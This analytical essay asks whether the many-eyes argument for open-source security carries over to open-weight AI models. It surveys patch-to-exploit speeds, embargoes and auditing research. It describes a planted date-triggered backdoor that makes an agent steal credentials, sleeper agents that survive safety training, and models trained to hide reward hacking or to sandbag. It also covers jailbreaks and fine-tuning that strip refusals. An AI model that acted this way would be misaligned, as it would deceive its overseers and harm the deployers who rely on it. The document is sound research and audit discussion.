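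It also matters who does the testing. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and few are likely to study the Linux software for smartcards as closely as a hostile government might. But Anderson thought users of open products might report problems more diligently. In the early 2000s, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If testing had grown in proportion to users, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson inferred that Linux had made up the difference through better original code, more effective testing or both. This inference is rough, because the number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how many people want to attack a product.

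Secrecy can fail suddenly when flaws are related, because finding one helps people find others. For some twenty years, banks protected the PINs of cash machine customers with specialised processors that few outsiders had examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

### Whether a fix takes anything from attackers

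Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if attackers would otherwise have found it. Rescorla built this condition into a simple model of the decision a researcher faces after discovering a vulnerability in a popular program.

If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a patch and everyone learns of the flaw, including attackers who had no idea it existed. They break into machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. Call the cost of these intrusions C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a probability *p* that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. That attacker first exploits it privately, at a cost of C_priv, and when the flaw eventually becomes public the world pays C_pub as well. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

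*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

*p* must exceed 83% if public exploitation does five times as much damage as private exploitation, and 50% if they do equal damage. Rescorla expected public exploitation to do more damage, because at the time many machines remained unpatched for months and far more attackers took part once a flaw was known.

To estimate *p*, he used his finding that two closed systems (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1) and two open ones (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) showed no clear sign of running out of flaws. A larger but more biased sample suggested that half of the flaws might be gone after roughly three years. Even then, he argued, harm that comes years later counts for less than the same harm today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting would be worthwhile only if discovery by attackers did at least 12% more damage than discovery by honest researchers, and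 he doubted that it did.

Rescorla concluded only that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing routine flaws was worth the effort. In the model, automatic updates strengthen the case for reporting by reducing C_pub. If they made public exploitation cost only a ninth as much as private exploitation, a rediscovery rate above 10% would be enough to justify reporting. If someone could repair a flaw without revealing it, the repair would create no new attackers. Rescorla notes that this is generally impossible in open-source software, where anyone can read the changes, but that a closed vendor might hide the repair in a routine update. However, he had heard rumours that attackers studied such updates to work out what they fixed.

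Ozment (2005) reached a different conclusion. Using evidence on how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered, he argued that searching for them is socially useful, though he did not consider his results conclusive. If several people tend to find the same flaws, repairs remove flaws that attackers might otherwise have found and used.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained a private group's records of more than 200 exploits, programs that use a vulnerability to break into a system. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and used zero-day vulnerabilities, those with no public patch. An exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody outside the group discovered and disclosed the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The rate of rediscovery is hard to interpret without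 its time interval. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year, but according to CyberScoop the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after fourteen years.

At a rate of 5.7% a year, fixing a hundred flaws would take fewer than six from rival finders in the first year, while revealing all hundred to anyone who reads the patches. But the figure covers only flaws that others disclosed, and attackers who rediscover a flaw usually don't announce it. The security blogger hboeck objects that nobody could calculate a true rate without knowing every zero-day that every group had found. The group whose flaws were studied may also have preferred ones that others were unlikely to notice. *Taking Stock*, a paper by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris also from 2017, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated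 that people independently rediscovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. Its sample came largely from browsers and phone software that many people were searching for flaws at the same time, which makes duplicates more likely.

Neither study gives the rate at which attackers rediscover flaws, which is required for Rescorla's inequality. Together they suggest that before language models this rate was low enough over a year for slow patching to matter a great deal, but too high over a decade for anyone to count on keeping a flaw secret.

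### Comparisons of open and closed software

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared published vulnerabilities in eight open and nine closed products, choosing popular programs with similar functions. He treated a vulnerability as unpatched if he could find no patch by the end of February 2009, at least four weeks after it had appeared in the American national database. The results varied widely:

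| Type of software | Closed products, share unpatched | Open products, share unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 66% | Firefox 20% |
| Email | Outlook Express 65% | Thunderbird 5% |
| Web server | Microsoft IIS 48% | Apache 26% |
| Office | Microsoft Office 4% | OpenOffice 21% |
| Operating system | Windows XP 31%, Mac OS X 7% | Red Hat 15%, Debian 14% |

The median share of flaws left unpatched was 17.6% for open products and 30.4% for closed ones. But six of the nine closed products came from Microsoft, which had left 4% of flaws unpatched in one and 66% in another. Schryen concluded that patching depended more on the vendor's policy than on whether the code was open, although he noted that open development seemed to prevent the worst patching records.

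Open products also had less severe vulnerabilities, with a median score of 5.7 out of 10 compared with 6.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only seventeen products, a fairly large difference could easily fail that test, so the study is weak evidence that open and closed software are equally secure. It also counts only published flaws, so it misses any that closed vendors fix without telling anyone.

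Because the database's disclosure dates were unreliable, Schryen did not measure how quickly vendors released patches. Ashish Arora and colleagues did so in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from two organisations that collected vulnerability reports. Open-source vendors released patches more quickly than closed-source ones. Disclosure also raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Some of the apparent effect of open code may therefore come from the pressure of public knowledge, which researchers can also apply to a closed-source vendor by setting a deadline for disclosure.

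Google's Project Zero searches other companies' products for flaws and gives each vendor 90 days before it publishes the details. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), the team found that between 2019 and 2021 Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix the flaws it reported, compared with 46 for Mozilla, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. The same team reported all these flaws under the same rules, but Google chose which flaws to look for, the Linux average is based on about 25 flaws, and a phone or server may receive a kernel fix long after the kernel's developers have written it. *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (Schneier, 2020) cites a less selective figure from GitHub. Fixes for open-source packages usually arrived just over a month after disclosure, though GitHub had no closed-source figure for comparison.

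Faster fixes do not show that openness helps defenders more, because attackers may also be faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Exploitation Attempts based on Vulnerabilities in Open Source Software* (2010), Sam Ransbotham used two years of alerts from systems that detect attacks on company networks. He found that attackers were more likely to exploit vulnerabilities in open-source software than in closed-source software, and that these attacks were more numerous and spread sooner and to more companies. This is the most direct evidence against the fifth premise, since it measures what attackers did. But the alerts recorded attempts, which do no harm to machines that have already been patched. The systems also counted only the attacks they recognised, and it may be easier to write rules that recognise attacks on a program whose source is public.

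All of these studies compare different products made by different people for different customers. None of them uses the cleaner test Anderson suggested, which would follow a single program after it had split into an open version and a closed one. On this evidence, open-source maintainers probably fix known flaws somewhat faster than closed-source vendors do, and attackers probably exploit known flaws faster in open-source software than in closed software.

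### From published patch to working attack

Attackers can often work out what vulnerability a patch fixed by comparing the program before and after the change, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take skill and time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, the security company Mandiant found in 2020 that attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities.

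In 2026 Anthropic tested how well its models could turn security patches into exploits, starting with 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws that the patches fixed, the first after 12 minutes and most of the others within 40. The model then built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. The first exploit was ready within an hour of the patch becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the repaired browser to users.

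The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model received the compiled files, a machine-made reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's own notice. It found 18 of the flaws in under six hours for about $2,200, and for some of them it built a complete attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic sells these models, so outsiders would need to repeat the tests before relying on the exact numbers, but other people have had similar results. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, used a language model to turn patches for the web framework React into a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. SC Media's commentary *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* describes the same process taking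 51 minutes for Drupal, a system for running websites, with a human intervening once when the model got stuck. Its author estimated that an expert would have needed at least a couple of days.

These are demonstrations by researchers, and there is less good evidence about real attackers. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cites an average of under 20 hours from disclosure to exploitation, but warns that the data may be less relevant than they appear. Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026) reports that Google has found an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them. AI has probably cut the time a capable attacker needs from days or weeks to hours, but it is much less clear how many attackers already work this way.

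Repairs have not sped up to match. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes the security firm Tuskira's analysis of 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Anthropic had found them with Mythos Preview and reported them over about nine weeks. The reports arrived at about 25 a day, and maintainers visibly fixed about one and a half a day. Only about 6% had a patch when Tuskira counted, although some maintainers may have fixed flaws without saying so. Anderson's assumption that somebody fixes each flaw immediately was always unrealistic, and is now even less realistic.

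AI affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. Faster exploits raise C_pub, which makes publishing a fix more dangerous. But rediscovery seems to have become much more common. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop that let customers pay nothing, he learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. If ten honest people find a flaw that quickly, a dishonest one may well have found it too, and leaving it unfixed protects nobody.

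### Embargoes and closed repositories

Open-source projects have long used embargoes to give defenders a head start. The person who finds a flaw, the maintainers and the main distributors keep it secret until an agreed date, then publish the patch and the explanation together.

The case of Anil Madhavapeddy shows why this has become difficult. He maintains cohttp, an OCaml library for web programs, and in August 2026 he privately received a report of a flaw that a model had found. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Madhavapeddy told his own AI agent only to look at how the library handled file paths, and in under a minute it had built a working exploit. He then posted his fix publicly so that more people could check it, and about ten minutes later saw requests trying the same kind of attack on his web server. This could have been a coincidence, because automated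 scanners try such requests on many servers all the time. The fix was public for two weeks before he released a repaired version.

In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's conclusion that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for an attacker to find it. If Madhavapeddy is right, an embargo has to conceal even the general area of the problem, which gets harder with each person who knows. An embargo can also fail without a leak. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a vulnerability called Dirty Frag. Within hours, The Decoder reports, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

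There is still a good argument for preparing fixes in private. The 18 days between Mozilla's public patch and its finished release gave attackers time they would not have had if both had appeared together. A project could avoid such gaps by developing security fixes in a closed code repository and publishing them only with the release, while keeping the rest of its code open. It would need to keep each fix secret only for as long as it takes to test and package it.

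But fewer people review private fixes, which is why Madhavapeddy published his. A mistake in a security patch can leave the flaw open or create a new one. Embargoes also favour large distributors that maintainers trust, while smaller projects that use the same code learn of the flaw when attackers do. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy himself emphasises faster patches and releases. That would narrow the gap without excluding anyone, but it would mean more work for maintainers who already have too many reports.

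A project could also keep all of its code closed at all times. Language models make this more attractive in one respect, because a company can now run thousands of automated reviews of its own source before release. Anderson dismissed such inside testing because a few dozen employees could never match the outside world, but that reason no longer holds. If attackers had only the compiled program, the company would have the advantage described in the earlier example, where attackers needed 5,000 hours to find each flaw instead of 1,000.

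However, that advantage depends on L staying large, and Anthropic's Windows test suggests that L may be shrinking. The model did well without source code, but it had a list of changed functions to guide its search. An attacker looking for unknown flaws would not have such a list. If models learn to read compiled programs almost as easily as source code, closing the code will do little to slow attackers, but will still shut out volunteers who might have fixed its flaws.

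## What counts as a flaw in an AI model

Almost everyone who runs ordinary software wants its vulnerabilities fixed. A bank and its customers both want the bank's web server patched, and a thief can't stop the bank from patching it. The software record therefore shows how well people find and repair mistakes that deployers want repaired. But some people who run AI models want to keep what makes the models dangerous.

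### Harms the deployer seeks and harms the deployer wants to avoid

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised another part of the government on open-weight models. CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* distinguishes harms the deployer seeks, such as cyberattacks or sexual images of people who never agreed to them, from harms the deployer wants to prevent, such as a break-in at a power company through a weakness in a model the company runs.

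CISA expected malicious deployers to get around many of the protections against harms they want to cause. It was more hopeful about harms that deployers don't want, because they will accept protections against them. It compared public study of models with the transparency of open-source software only when discussing unwanted harms.

A defect is a behaviour or weakness that the model's deployer does not want. A dangerous capability is an ability that can help someone cause serious harm and that a malicious deployer wants to keep.

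The difference matters most for the fourth premise, that fixes reach the copies in use. Suppose a thousand organisations run a model, five of them are criminal, and 990 install an update. An update that closes a vulnerability protects those 990. But if the update removes an ability that the criminals rely on, they will be among the ten that don't install it, and it will prevent none of their crimes.

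A common alternative is to define a flaw by the rule it breaks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This suits the paper's purpose of creating a single form for reporting problems to many AI companies at once. But developers, deployers and the public can have different policies, and the 12 existing reporting systems the paper compares differ in what they accept. Google's programme for AI vulnerabilities, for example, accepts reports of only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it lists. A definition based on what the deployer wants is more useful for the many-eyes argument, because the deployer decides whether to install a repair.

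### Six examples

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on your own machines. Researchers at the security company Cyera found a flaw in it much like Heartbleed. Ollama did not check the sizes stated in a model file against the file's real length, so an attacker who uploaded a file with false sizes could obtain other people's conversations and secret keys from the server's memory.

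Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports that about 300,000 Ollama servers are exposed to the internet. Cyera says Ollama accepts outside connections by default, whereas MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, says it does so only if the user changes a setting, as many do. Either way, practically everyone who runs Ollama wants the fix, and an attacker can't stop them from installing it, so the many-eyes argument applies just as it does to other software. But the mistake was in Ollama's code, so the example supports publishing that code and isn't evidence for or against publishing a model's weights.

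The second example, insecure code, does involve the weights. CrowdStrike, another security company, gave the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks, with and without irrelevant details about who the code was for. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without the details, and 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Another language model graded the code, and was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

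CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write bad code for Tibetans, and suspects that training it to follow Chinese political rules gave certain words negative associations. Almost any deployer would want this defect fixed if they knew about it. CrowdStrike offers no way to repair the model, and advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they will use it.

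A planted backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open-weight agent, a model that can operate other programs, was fine-tuned on pairs of nearly identical conversations. One conversation in each pair gave the date as 2026 and included an extra command that sent passwords or keys to an outsider. The resulting agent did its normal work, but also stole credentials when it received a 2026 date. A deployer would want to remove such a behaviour or switch to another model, but must first know that it exists.

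Excessive agreement with users, or sycophancy, is less straightforward. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model, and those who talked to the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet in both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

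So the people a fix for sycophancy would protect may not want it, and Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to provide one. Developers can make a model less sycophantic, as Cheng and colleagues did for their experiment, and they may do so if the behaviour becomes extreme enough. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025, that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. But users disagree about milder cases. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in about 9% of the discussions it examined. Other users valued the behaviour as emotional support and compared it to techniques from psychotherapy.

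Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly into either of CISA's two classes. A company that runs a flattering model because customers like it isn't trying to damage those customers' friendships, but it isn't trying very hard to prevent the damage either. Deployers who care about that damage would consider sycophancy a defect, but others may never install a fix.

The last two examples are abilities. A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities can help its deployer repair a program or break into it. A model that gives detailed help with dangerous biology could endanger many people who have never used it. Developers can try to leave the relevant knowledge out of the training data or train the model to refuse, but a deployer who wants the help will look for a model without these restrictions.

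| Example | Who is harmed | Who wants it fixed | Is there a fix? | Would the person able to cause the harm install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability in software that runs a model | Deployers and their users | Nearly every deployer | Yes, a patch | The attacker wouldn't, but the deployer can and so shuts the attacker out |
| Insecure code after certain prompts | Deployers and users of the code | Nearly every deployer | Partly: testing and checking the code, perhaps retraining | Yes, because the deployer causes the harm by accident |
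| Planted backdoor | Deployers and their users | Everyone but the attacker and any accomplices | Sometimes, once somebody detects it | The attacker wouldn't, but the deployer would |
| Excessive agreement | Users and people close to them | Some users, developers and deployers | Yes, at least in part | Often not, because users like the behaviour |
| Skill at finding software vulnerabilities | Owners and users of the software attacked | Potential victims, though many also need the skill for defence | Not without taking the skill from defenders too | No |
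| Detailed help with dangerous biology | The public | Almost everyone except those who would misuse it | Partly: filtered training data and trained refusals | No |

### When defenders need the same ability

Skill at finding vulnerabilities is the hardest of the six to classify. The model that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD would have found it just as well for an attacker. Defenders and attackers may do nearly the same work until the defender writes a patch or the attacker writes an exploit. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) accepts that the capabilities that help defenders find and repair vulnerabilities also help malicious actors attack at scale.

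A developer could in theory train a model to be bad at this work. Defenders would then lose a tool that overworked maintainers badly need, and attackers who had the weights of an earlier version would keep using it.

OpenAI has instead tried to separate the users by giving verified defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. The model helps with work such as figuring out what a compiled program does without its source code. It does not need to recognise a malicious request by itself, because OpenAI has already checked who is asking. That check works only while OpenAI keeps the weights private, since anyone with the weights could run the model without being verified.

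A dangerous capability can still do more good than harm. CISA reports that security specialists generally agree that publishing tools useful for both attack and defence has helped defenders more, partly because many attackers get such tools anyway. It cites no measurements, and most older tools needed a skilled operator, so the balance may differ for a model that supplies much of the skill. Even if CISA is right, defenders benefit from having the capability, not from anyone finding or removing a flaw in the model.

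### Failed refusals

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. Whether a jailbreak reveals a defect depends on who runs the model.

A company that serves a closed model is its deployer and doesn't want to help customers make malware, so it considers a jailbreak a defect. The same is true of a company that runs an open-weight model as a service. In both cases, the customer who wants the harmful answer doesn't control the weights, and an outsider's report of the jailbreak is useful.

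Someone who downloads the weights to make malware sees the model's refusals as the flaw. A jailbreak is one way around them, and fine-tuning can remove them more thoroughly. This deployer has no reason to upgrade to a version that refuses more reliably. Publishing a model's weights can therefore turn a defect that its developer wanted to fix into something that some deployers want to keep, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

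Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that jailbreaks don't belong in the vulnerability catalogue, because the catalogue exists to track discrete weaknesses that somebody can fix, and jailbreaks exploit something common to models in general. On this view, the fault lies with an application that doesn't detect or limit hostile input. Nvidia allows one exception, a deliberately planted backdoor, which belongs to a particular set of weights.

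Nvidia says that model weights rarely contain discrete weaknesses, and it also signed the July 2026 letter that cited open-source software as a precedent for open weights. These positions are compatible, since a community can improve the applications around a model. But the software precedent consists largely of people fixing discrete weaknesses. If Nvidia is right about weights, the precedent applies mainly to the code around a model, which developers can publish without publishing the model.

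### Hidden aims

Suppose training has left a model with an aim that its deployer would reject, and the model acts on it only when nobody is likely to notice. Almost everyone would want this defect repaired, except people who planted the aim or share it. Even a criminal would install the repair, because he wants a model that does what he asks.

In this respect a hidden aim fits the many-eyes argument better than any of the abilities do, although the possible harm is just as serious. However, a hidden aim is hard to find. Ordinary testing in 2025 could have missed the backdoor in the *SilentCall* experiment, which needed a 2026 date to activate. Further training may not remove such behaviour by accident either. *SilentCall* cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, who built models with similar triggers and found that the hidden behaviour persisted through safety training.

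Access to the weights might help people find flaws in a model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. One has 360 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. A trigger phrase is also a fairly definite target, whereas an aim that developed by accident during training may have no trigger, and nobody would know what to search for.

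CISA, like the Open Source Initiative, warns that outsiders can learn only a limited amount from a model's weights without its training data. With a fully open model, they could also search the data for the source of an unwanted aim. Most deployers would welcome the findings, but with open weights alone they may never learn that they need them.

### Whether the flaw is in the model or in its use

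The same ability can be a defect or an asset depending on the user, so it may not make sense to look for flaws in the model at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made the best-known case for this view in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2024.

One of their examples is phishing, in which an email tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other urgent message from work. The linked page makes it malicious, and the model has no access to that page, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

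Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly about biology. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to avoid giving any help. They also thought that the dangerous information was easy to find online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They objected that an OpenAI study comparing language models with the internet as sources of such information left out whether AI could help with those harder steps. Their doubts about the danger concerned the models of early 2024 and may not hold for more capable ones.

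Nobody can sort abilities into defects and assets by examining the weights. The definitions above allow for this because they depend on what the deployer wants. A security instructor, for example, might want a model that writes insecure code as material for students. But hardly any deployer wants a memory leak or a stolen password, and deployers' wishes are usually clear enough to predict whether they will install a given repair, which is all the many-eyes argument requires.

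Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents and hostile inputs. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever the user intends. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that some protections belong in the model, depending on the case. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view in a note on sexual images of adults. A model can't tell whether the person depicted has consented, but many developers accept a ban on all nudity because it restricts users much less than a ban on all emails would. A similar trade-off might be possible in biology, if a model could still help most biologists without a small body of especially dangerous knowledge.

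Accepting the objection would also do little for the many-eyes argument. If misuse comes from the context and not from a flaw in the model, outsiders have nothing in the model to find and repair, however many of them look. Narayanan and Kapoor do suggest that open and closed release may not differ much in safety, because defences against misuse mostly have to be outside the model and because a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do. Neither reason depends on many people examining the weights. They also grant that closed models may have one advantage, since the company can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and notice a pattern that no single request would reveal.

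## What outsiders have found in AI models, with and without the weights

The first two premises of the many-eyes argument are that competent people look at a system and that they find its flaws. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone look, but examining a model is different from reading a program. Outsiders have also found a lot in models whose weights they never had.

### What the weights allow

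Nobody can locate the source of DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write worse code for customers in Tibet the way a programmer can point to the place in OpenSSL where the code should have checked a message's length. The model consists of 671 billion numbers, each of which affects many behaviours, and each behaviour depends on a great many numbers. Reviewers learn practically nothing from reading the weights, so people who download a model study it mainly by experiment.

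The simplest experiment is to send a model inputs and read its outputs, which is called black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this much, because it shows how the system behaves and can be done on any model, open or closed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare it to evaluating software without being able to read or modify the code. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model misbehaves on one ordinary request in 100,000, then 10,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. If the behaviour needs a trigger that nobody tries, testing won't reveal it, however many people take part.

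People who have the weights can do more, partly because their copy of the model stays the same. Other researchers can check a surprising result on exactly the same weights. A company can change a closed model at any time, so a test that worked in March may fail in April for reasons outsiders can't determine.

They can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that knew its user's gender but, when asked, said it had no such information. Its activations nevertheless showed strong signals for "female". The authors chose this example for its clarity, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does. Testers who see only outputs can find cases where a model flatters users according to their politics, but they can never rule it out. Casper and colleagues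 suggest that if a model's activations contained no sign of whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't flatter users in this way.

Researchers can also alter the activations. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) used this method to look for bias in models' predictions, and often found a substantial amount where ordinary queries had shown little. Varying the queries in a different way then confirmed that the bias was real, so someone without the weights could have found it, but only with the right queries.

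Finally, anyone with the weights can retrain the model and see what changes. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that adjusting a limited part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the researcher doesn't know what triggers it and the examples don't closely resemble the behaviour. This could be very useful against backdoors like the one in *SilentCall*, which needed a 2026 date to activate. The authors have shown this only in controlled settings and have not compared it with other methods.

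None of this reveals where a behaviour came from. Casper and colleagues argue that to find out, auditors need "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, the code, and the developer's notes and internal test results. A developer who publishes only the weights withholds all of these. The notes might show, for example, that everyone who rated the model's answers came from a similar background, which would suggest particular biases to test for.

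### Experiments with planted behaviours

It's hard to say how good outsiders are at finding flaws in real models, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Researchers get around this with auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask others to find it without telling them what it is.

In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high marks from whatever grades its answers instead of doing the job properly, and to conceal it. Three of four teams discovered this aim, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. In another auditing game from 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

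The first game shows that outsiders can find a concealed aim, but four teams are too few to show how reliably. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate. Teams also differ in skill and luck, and with so few of them, nobody can separate these differences from the effect of the access each team had. The researchers can't simply ask the same teams to try again, because those teams now know the answer.

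Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They made 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

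The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool and finished each attempt with ten guesses. Another model judged whether any of the guesses was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three most effective tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read the results. One tool made the model continue a piece of raw text, another gave it the first words of its own answer, and the third had it write the user's next message. The third tool worked particularly well on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. These models repeatedly wrote messages from users who said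 they worked there, which revealed the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with weaker training against confession. No tool that used activations helped with this behaviour.

Tools that used the internals did less well. On the easiest models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. This was partly because the agent didn't know what to do with the evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics correctly pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

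The experiment is evidence that access to activations added little for this agent, but it doesn't show that having the weights added little. The successful tools depend on controlling exactly what text the model receives and where its answer begins. Anyone who runs the weights has this control, while customers of a closed service have it only if the company allows it. Plain chat, at 35.5%, is closer to what a company must offer the public.

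It also leaves open how well any of these methods would work on a flaw that nobody planted. Text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because it prompted them to produce similar text. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier than real cases, because such narrow training leaves traces that a gradually acquired flaw might not leave.

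The study is a good example of how open weights help research. Most of its authors work at Anthropic or hold fellowships there, but they used Meta's model. They could also use a tool that the company Goodfire had already published for interpreting that model's activations. They then released all 56 models so that others could test better methods on them.

### Two public searches

In August 2024 the research institute Ai2 offered its fully open model Olmo to the hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 flaw reports. The organisers began by telling the hackers they would find nothing wrong, and gave them documentation full of deliberately exaggerated claims to disprove.

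A panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the hacker had found one prompt that made the model misbehave in a way that everyone already knew about. In ordinary software, one input that leaks a password is enough to prove a vulnerability. But language models normally give some bad answers, so the panel wanted evidence of systematic failure and had to review each submission almost like a small scientific paper.

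The organisers paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000. They offered $500 awards for systematic failures and, on the first day, added $50 awards for interesting single prompts. They had to restrict the $50 awards by that evening because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks. One security engineer earned $2,350, almost a third of the total, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. If everyone else received only $50 and $500 awards, the panel paid for at most about a dozen systematic failures.

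Some of the results were useful. Another participant, with a background in policy, showed that Olmo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel changed the model's documentation to exclude this use. While reading the reports, the panel also found a mistake of its own. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to block harmful requests, but the organisers had set it up only to ask Olmo again with an instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Nobody could have found this mistake in Olmo's weights, because it lay in how the organisers had connected the two models.

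Olmo is among the most open models, but the contest made little use of this. Most of the accepted reports came through a web page where participants typed prompts and read answers, much as they could have done with a closed model. McGregor and colleagues write that participants lacked tools such as programs for automated attacks, including ones that use the weights. In an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a winner says that automatic testing was a huge boost to anyone who used the more difficult way of submitting reports.

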